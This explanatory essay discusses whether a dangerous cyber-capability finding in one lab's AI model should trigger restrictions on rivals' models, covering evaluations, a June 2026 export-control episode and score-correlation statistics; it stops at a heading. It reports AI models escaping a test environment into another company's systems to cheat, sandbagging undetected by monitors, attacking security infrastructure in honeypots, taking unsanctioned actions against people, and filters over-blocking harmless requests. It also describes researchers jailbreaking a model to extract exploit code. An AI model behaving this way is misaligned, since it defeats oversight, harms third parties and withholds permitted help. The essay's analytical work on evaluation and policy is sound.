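# Should a dangerous capability found in one lab's AI model trigger restrictions on similar models elsewhere?

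## What a dangerous-capability finding is and what can follow from it

A dangerous-capability finding is a test result or report that an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a weapon or attacking computer networks. Developers and government institutes run such tests, and a finding normally affects only the model they tested. But other companies' models may have the same ability. Suppose a lab reports that its new model can find serious flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Three rivals sell models that are about as capable overall, but nobody has tested them for this ability. Does the first lab's result justify restricting the other three?

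In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days (flaws nobody had known about) in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic's previous model had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic had not trained the model for this. Carlini and colleagues attributed the ability to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which rival labs were pursuing too. Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of partners, but it could not control other companies' models. By June 2026 the US government had restricted models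 from two companies within two weeks.

The source model is the model that was tested, and a candidate model is any rival lab's model that might also be restricted. A cross-lab trigger is a rule or practice by which a finding in the source model leads to action on candidate models.

### From a threat to a verdict

An evaluation starts from a threat. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, staff first describe who might cause what harm and how. They then use that description to set a threshold, the level of ability at which the risk becomes real. The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Cybersecurity has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level removes bottlenecks that now limit attackers, for instance by automating whole operations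 against reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the Critical level can produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems with no human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only the goal.

Testers then choose tasks that stand in for the threat, try to get the model's best performance on them (called elicitation), and compare the score with a level they set beforehand. A score above that level can lead to slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. An internal committee weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, so the verdict is a judgement that doesn't rest on any single score.

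OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives an example. The Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. Since those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine, and it gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. On this evidence, OpenAI declared Astra its first model to reach Critical.

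Labs draw their thresholds in different places. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. The nearest threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies to a model that significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy weapons of catastrophic potential. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), leaves each company that signs it to define its own risk tiers, as long as the tiers are measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. "Critical" at one lab therefore has no fixed meaning at another, but other labs can use the underlying result if it shows which tasks the model did, with what tools, and how often.

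### What a score leaves open

A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. OpenAI tests with the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps) and with a version of the model that almost never refuses, and it still treats any one result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that the EU code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation (methods for drawing out a model's abilities) that matches what likely misusers could manage. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found that, on certain tasks where models act as agents, differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions did.

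Computing time is the clearest case. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and performance was still improving at that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that no model had finished this simulation with a budget below 30 million tokens. On shorter hacking tasks, one recent model could reliably do work that takes a human about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens, and about four hours with 50 million. An attacker needs no special skill to buy that improvement. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports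 gains of up to 59% from a tenfold larger token budget.

Scores can also change between versions of a model with the same name. A newer version of Mythos Preview tested by AISI finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it solved an industrial-control simulation that the earlier version had failed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform in tests without its monitors detecting it. The model had been told to underperform, but the result makes any low score that depends on a model's cooperation weaker evidence of what the model can do.

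If one of the three untested rivals reports a modest result from a test with a small token budget, that is weak evidence that its model lacks the ability. The source model had forty times the token budget, so any difference between the two results would mostly reflect the budgets.

High scores can also overstate the danger. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Physical obstacles matter even more in biology. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found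 no significant effect on completing the multi-step work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for current ones, but it does show that a written test can be a poor measure of the harm it represents. CSIS recommends measuring how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular outcome, given the money, materials and skills that actor already has. The same model may help a trained team a great deal and a lone amateur very little, or the reverse.

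### Capability, disposition and safeguards

News reports often confuse findings about a model's capabilities, dispositions and safeguards. A capability is something a model can do when someone tries hard to make it, and a disposition is what it tends to do when no one is pushing it toward a particular behavior. Safeguards stop users from reaching a capability the model has, and a jailbreak is a way around them.

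Capability and disposition are also modelled differently. In the standard model of test results, a system with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and a sets how sharply the probability changes around b. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For dispositions, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, replace this curve with a product of two, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), scaled so that its peak is 1. Here θ measures the disposition, and success is likely only when it lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, since an agent can be too reckless or too timid for the task. They found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently because of their dispositions, and that these differences were predictable. "At least as strong as the source model"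 therefore has a meaning for a given capability, because models can be ranked from weaker to stronger, but dispositions have no comparable order.

A model's capability, behavior and safeguards can vary independently. According to OpenAI's figures, Astra was better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also behaved better and had stronger safeguards. In "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of the harmful cyber requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

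A model's disposition also shifts with the setting. ITPro's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI tried to dupe devs in social engineering attack* covers AISI tests in which two models took 19 unsanctioned actions against people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol. Sol looks restrained in these tests but reckless in OpenAI's honeypots, so a single disposition test is a poor basis for ranking two labs' models.

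A successful jailbreak, for its part, is only as serious as the capability behind it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore want developers to test every model twice, with safeguards and without. They draw different conclusions from each pair of results:

| | Safeguards on: the model refuses | Safeguards on: the model complies |
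|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards off: no dangerous capability** | Sale and open release both look safe | Release may still be safe, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Safeguards off: dangerous capability** | Access through the developer's own servers may be acceptable; open release is not | No release until the safeguards are stronger |

Bowen and colleagues surveyed the industry in early 2025 and found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, and that outside evaluators mostly saw the version with safeguards. Someone who probes a rival's model through an ordinary customer account also sees that version. If the model refuses a request, they learn about its safeguards but not what it could do without them. The EU code now calls for signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards,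 though it exempts models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

### The range of responses

The mildest response is to tell people about the finding. On 7 August, before it had reached a verdict, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The next step is retesting, with more effort or by outsiders, followed by stronger safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring). These safeguards add overhead. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored.

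A developer can also limit which customers can use a model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name the model's skill at building exploits as a primary reason. A developer can go further by delaying a release, withdrawing a model already on sale, or stopping training. The EU code lists withdrawal and recall among the steps a signatory must take where necessary if it cannot show that the risks are acceptable. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules, including through recalls, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

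OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but its response to Astra was more limited. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, and continued smaller work under tighter controls. The two-week pause followed an incident in which OpenAI models had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the evaluation. That was a failure of disposition and containment as much as a sign of capability. On 3 September, 27 days after the first notice, OpenAI released Astra broadly with extra safeguards. So even a finding at a lab's highest threshold need not lead to a ban, and there is a case for treating a rival's model that only might share the ability no more harshly.

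Most of these steps fail for an open-weight model that is already out, because anyone can download its parameters to machines the developer does not control. The developer can take down its download page, and a government can forbid companies to host the model, but neither measure removes the copies people already have. Monitoring and customer limits work only while requests pass through the developer's servers. The copies keep their refusal training, but users can remove it with further training, as Bowen and colleagues point out. Stopping the developer's training prevents a successor, but others can still build on the released version. The EU code's duty to protect a model from theft ends once the model's parameters are public. A restriction on an open-weight candidate therefore has to come before release, when there is likely to be the least evidence about the model.

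### Four questions about the untested rivals

Whether to restrict the three rivals' models depends on four things that people tend to argue about all at once:

- Does the finding carry over? An ability that grew out of general coding skill seems more likely to recur elsewhere than a habit one lab trained in by accident.
- To which models? "About the same strength" could refer to test scores, computing power or a shared base model, and each would pick out a different set.
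- How sure must one be? A false positive, a model treated as having a dangerous capability that it lacks, takes a useful tool away from the people who defend networks. A miss leaves the tool with attackers. Asking a lab to retest should need much less evidence than making it withdraw a product.
- Who acts? Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot commit alone to the measures it recommends for the whole industry, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. OpenAI's framework does provide for other labs' models, but in the loosening direction: if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may, under certain conditions, lower its own. That leaves governments, or an agreement among labs such as the proposal for coordinated pausing.

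## June 2026: restrictions at Anthropic, then at OpenAI

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from using either version. By 25 June it had also asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. The evidence only partly supports the idea that a danger found in one lab's model led to restrictions on a rival's.

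### What Amazon's researchers reported

Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic gave the paper to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus (an older and weaker Anthropic line), so the original experiment covered more than the model that later made the news.

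The argument was mostly about "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real. Attackers can build on them, and defenders need them to check that patches work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. He added that Amazon did not claim Fable could search the whole Linux kernel for security bugs (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

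Administration officials described something far more serious, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic denies that any reported jailbreak did this. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government.

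### The order of 12 June

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. On Friday 12 June officials began calling Anthropic, and the two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

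At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

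Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. It lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that he cited:

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 covers exports that might serve military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to foreigners from everywhere, without explaining which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.
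- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive answers to their prompts and never see the model's parameters. Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce might reply that a foreign lab can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak, because the rules already exclude compiled software from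 this kind of control even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more willing to see a legal basis. The rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and a model's answer about how to build an attack tool might qualify. That argument supports controlling some answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which the two sides disputed. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on the ground that access is not a release.

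Commerce's choice of legal tool mattered to rival labs as much as whether the tool was valid. An "is informed" letter binds the company that receives it and covers the models it names. Commerce did not have to say what would count as a similar model, or show that Fable differed from the models it did not restrict.

### Why the government said it acted

Officials gave several reasons for the order in the days after it. The reasons are compatible, but they have very different consequences for other labs' models.

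| Reason officials gave | What it would imply for a rival's model |
|---|---|
| Amazon had jailbroken Fable | Restrict any model with a comparable jailbreak |
| Government systems needed some weeks of hardening before such a capable model was widely available | Restrict any model that is as good at hacking, whether or not anyone has jailbroken it |
| Military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models | Restrict foreign access to any equally capable model, but not necessarily domestic access |
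| Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | Restrict nobody else, unless they refuse too |

At first, the administration's conduct best fit the last row. On 13 June, The Information reported that the White House had no plan to extend the controls to other AI companies. According to DigitalToday, which relayed the report, an official said the order was issued because Anthropic had refused to fix vulnerabilities.

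Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had then put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order when it came. The law firm Steptoe quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, who could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing what the threat was and how likely other models were to share it.

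### Eight other models, the same result

Anthropic then tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. For the single exploit demonstration, Anthropic tried eight models from three developers, and all eight reproduced it:

- from Anthropic, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
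- from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- from the Chinese company Moonshot, Kimi K2.7

The government restricted none of the eight. Lutnick's order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Five of the eight models were its own, and its post gives no success rates or number of attempts. But outsiders had reached much the same view. In their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, Stamos and other security leaders told the government that GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi could replicate what had alarmed it. The letter had more than 40 signatories by the evening of 14 June and nearly 150 two days later. CyberScoop, a trade publication, wrote in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* that the capabilities in Amazon's report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. The basic claim looks solid, even without detailed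 data from Anthropic.

The task in the replication is too easy to separate strong models from weak ones, since even Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from 2025, can do it. All eight models are on the flat top of the ability curve described earlier, where even a large difference in ability barely changes the score. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that Amazon had exposed something unique to Fable, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 could match what Fable might do with its safeguards fully off.

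That second question may have worried officials more. Fable and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. If so, the small jailbreak mattered as a warning that a larger one would follow. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that such jailbreaks were imminent. Anthropic responds that most jailbreaks are narrow. It had set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the reported jailbreaks got only into that margin. Thousands of hours of testing before the release produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually.

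On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one developer, whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard, and whether it would send such letters to anyone else (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

### If many models can do it

People drew opposite lessons from the shared result. One was that consistency required restricting every model that could do the same thing. Hardly anyone argued for this in June, and critics of the order mostly raised it to argue that the order was absurd. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same standard, applied across the industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Moussouris asked whether the government would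 now control every US model, since the others had fewer guardrails than Fable and had, or would soon have, almost all of its capabilities.

The other lesson is to restrict none of the models, because restricting one achieves nothing when an attacker can switch to another. The signatories took this position, and Anthropic used the same idea in its later proposal for grading jailbreaks, in which the grade depends on how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools already allow.

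The problem with the no-gain argument is that every lab can use it. Suppose three labs sell models that can each disable a power grid. Each lab can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing while the other two remain on sale. All three models stay available, although withdrawing them together might have prevented an attack. The argument shows that restricting one model alone is useless, but not that the shared ability is safe. Schneier (2026), in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, takes a similar view. He attributes the danger to the general rise in AI capabilities and thinks a real solution would require collective action that is not currently possible.

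But "restrict none" was the better conclusion for the behaviour in Amazon's report. Defenders routinely find and demonstrate flaws, so a general restriction would have burdened them heavily. It would also have left Kimi K2.7 in use, because a US order cannot withdraw a Chinese model that people are already running. Moussouris had dealt with an overly broad rule before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among dozens of countries, added controls on "intrusion software" worded so broadly that they also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She then spent years helping to negotiate exemptions.

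None of this applies to full, autonomous attacks. Far fewer models could carry those out, so a restriction might have kept the ability from someone. Evidence for such a restriction would have to come from tests of that ability, and Amazon's report included none.

### OpenAI's limited release

On 22 June, ten days after the order, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found no explanation for why this release went ahead while Anthropic's models stayed off. The release is hard to reconcile with a rule that restricts any model as capable as Mythos 5, although similar scores on one test do not show that two models are equally dangerous, and OpenAI aimed the product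 at security companies and researchers. It also shows that the Fable order had not stopped releases across the whole industry.

The government treated GPT-5.6 differently, asking OpenAI to give the model first to a small set of approved partners. The request was reported on 25 June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The preview began on 26 June with about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name.

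OpenAI agreed to the request but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company had accepted a short-term limit as the best route to a wider release. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

GPT-5.6 had been tested, unlike the three rivals in the opening example, and OpenAI had shown the government its capabilities before the launch. On ExploitBench, the flagship version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a full working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of its Critical threshold. The government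 therefore based its restrictions on evidence about GPT-5.6 itself, even if it used an Anthropic model as the measure.

### Did the first restriction cause the second?

Most of the evidence suggests that Amazon's finding did not lead to the OpenAI restriction. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. The same source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and added, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber." Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, whereas the Anthropic order had come from the Commerce Department. Nobody claimed that Amazon's jailbreak worked on GPT-5.6.

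The word "Mythos-like" reflects an older connection, since officials had been worried from the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of technology and science advisers. He said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had in effect told Washington he had built a cyber weapon, and that this "got everyone really worried". By June, the government was judging other models against Mythos. According to a CNN report carried by Hiru News, both OpenAI and the administration saw GPT-5.6 as "on par" with it.

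If that account is right, a capability finding from April led to restrictions at a rival lab, but the jailbreak finding from June did not. But the accounts come from unnamed sources, and the government has not published its reasoning.

The Fable order could also have influenced OpenAI in a less direct way. Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Altman knew by then what had happened to Anthropic, which, according to the government, had refused a request to pause. This probably affected OpenAI's willingness to agree, though no one involved has said so.

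### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, the day OpenAI's preview began, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for selected users. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that these were more than 100 US companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

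Fable 5 stayed blocked, so for a few days Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was the only version available. This makes little sense as a response to a jailbreak of Fable, but more sense if the aim was to control who could use the underlying model, since Mythos 5 went to a list of known organisations and Fable was for the general public.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

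- look for security risks and deal with them before others find them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic also trained a new filter for Fable, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Commerce's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new filter also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that reproduced the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. The fix therefore probably did little to reduce what a determined user could get from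 the models on the market.

GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration had given the release a green light, but a White House official rejected that description, saying that no such permission "is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the official cited Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory federal licensing of AI models.

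Many critics of the episode complained that nobody could predict what the government would do, though they did not object to it restricting dangerous models. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, called the policy "ad hoc" and "transactional". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the reversals were bad for investors and did not help security. Ball told Axios, in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), that suddenly cutting off all foreign use of America's best models had undercut the administration's own programme for exporting AI. A lab preparing its next model in July could tell that a "Mythos-like" model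 might be restricted, but the government had not said which tests it would use to decide.

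## How closely different labs' models resemble each other in test scores and errors

Officials could call GPT-5.6 "Mythos-like" because OpenAI had shown them what it could do. When nobody has tested a rival's model for a dangerous ability, its scores on other tests may be the only evidence. Those scores are useful because models that do well on one test usually do well on most others, whichever lab built them. The more a result depends on general ability, rather than on something one lab did differently, the better those scores predict it.

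### A general part and a specific part

The usual statistical description splits a score in two:

s = w·g + u

Here s is a model's score on a task, g is its general ability, and w is the task's weight, or how much the score rises with general ability. The remainder, u, is specific to that model on that task. It is positive if the lab trained its model especially well for the task and negative if the lab neglected the task. It also includes luck and differences in elicitation.

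Take a hacking test with a weight of 1, on which a score of 75 or more counts as dangerous. The source model has a general ability of 80 and scores 84, so its specific part is 4. An untested rival also has a general ability of 80. If the two labs' specific parts are unrelated, the best guess for the rival is 80, because the extra 4 points belong to the source model alone. The rival's chance of reaching 75 then depends on how widely specific parts vary from model to model (these figures assume a bell curve):

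| Standard deviation of the specific part | Range that covers 95% of rivals with ability 80 | Chance that one such rival reaches 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 76 to 84 | 99% |
| 5 points | 70 to 90 | 84% |
| 10 points | 60 to 100 | 69% |

A regulator who has seen only the 84 can't do this calculation without knowing how much of the score is general and how much is specific. The task's weight might be 0.75, which would make the general part 60 and the specific part 24. In that case, most rivals with the same general ability would score well below 75. Finding out requires running the test on several other models whose general ability is already known. Anthropic did a simple version of this in June, when it gave eight other models the exploit task from Amazon's report.

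### From 77 models to a capability index

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied this idea across many developers' models to predict what larger models would do without training any. They collected scores for 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis to look for a few weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models.

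Three such components explained about 97% of the variation, and the largest alone explained nearly 80%. That one was roughly an average of all the tests. The other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming. Ruan and colleagues also linked the components to the computing power used in training:

S ≈ θ·log(C) + ν

S is the model's position on the components and C is its training compute. The constants θ and ν differ between families, so one developer may get more ability from the same compute than another. But if two models have the same S, the theory predicts the same performance on harder tasks, whoever built them. Ruan and colleagues tested this by using only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent. The prediction was accurate, which gives some support for applying findings about one lab's models to another's.

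However, Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the components largely reflect model size rather than ability. Big models beat small ones on nearly everything, so a sample with a wide range of sizes will produce one dominant component almost regardless of what the tests measure. Kearns instead uses a statistical model that allows for measurement error and in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence scores. On data from a public leaderboard, this removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unseen tests more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues. Leading labs' models are all very large, so a component that mostly measured size would hardly separate the three rivals.

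The best-known measure of general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. Few models have taken all the same tests, so Epoch uses the models that took more than one to work out how hard each test is, then rates models higher if they do well on harder tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which Epoch developed with researchers from Google DeepMind.

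A single scale works fairly well because models that rank high on one test tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks put the models in the same order. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks in the same subject. For comparison, scores on different tests of human mental ability correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (2024).

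### What general ability leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the differences in test scores that remain after accounting for general ability. In its data, the general component explained about half the variation, much less than in the 2024 study, which used older tests and different models. A second, much smaller component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch called it "Claudiness", and it seems to reflect one company's priorities.

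Epoch offers two explanations for the large general component, and benchmark tables would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves a model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities must be improved separately, but scores still rise together because customers want all of them and every lab works on them all.

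In a deep world, a rival model that matched the source model's general level would have the dangerous ability even if its developer hadn't tried to add it. In a contingent world, it would have the ability only if its developer had invested in that skill or a closely related one. Few customers pay for help making a pathogen, so labs have little commercial reason to invest in that skill. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview favours the deep view, at least for hacking, because the company said it had not trained the model to write exploits.

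A study of newer models gives a rough idea of how large the specific part is. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared coding and science scores for 34 models from ten labs. The coding test was SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, and the science test was GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level questions. The scores correlated at 0.72, and the best-fitting line was:

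science score = 0.513 × coding score + 46.4

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on coding, so the line predicts 87.9 on science, but the model scored 91.3. The typical miss was larger, at 8.2 points, and a 95% prediction range extended about 16 points either side of the line. If specific parts varied that much in the hacking example, the rival would have about a 73% chance of reaching 75.

Amin also ran a test that resembles the problem a regulator would face. He fitted the line to every lab but one, then used it to predict the omitted lab's science scores from its coding scores. Across the four labs with enough models, the average error was 9.2 points, ranging from 6.5 for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic.

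These figures probably exaggerate the uncertainty, since one coding test is a cruder measure of general ability than an index of 41 tests. Amin mostly used scores that the labs reported themselves, under conditions they chose. Giving one model, GPT-5.4, more computing time moved it 7.8 points relative to the line, almost as much as the typical prediction error, so some of the apparent gap between labs may come from differences in how the models were tested.

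### Do models make the same mistakes?

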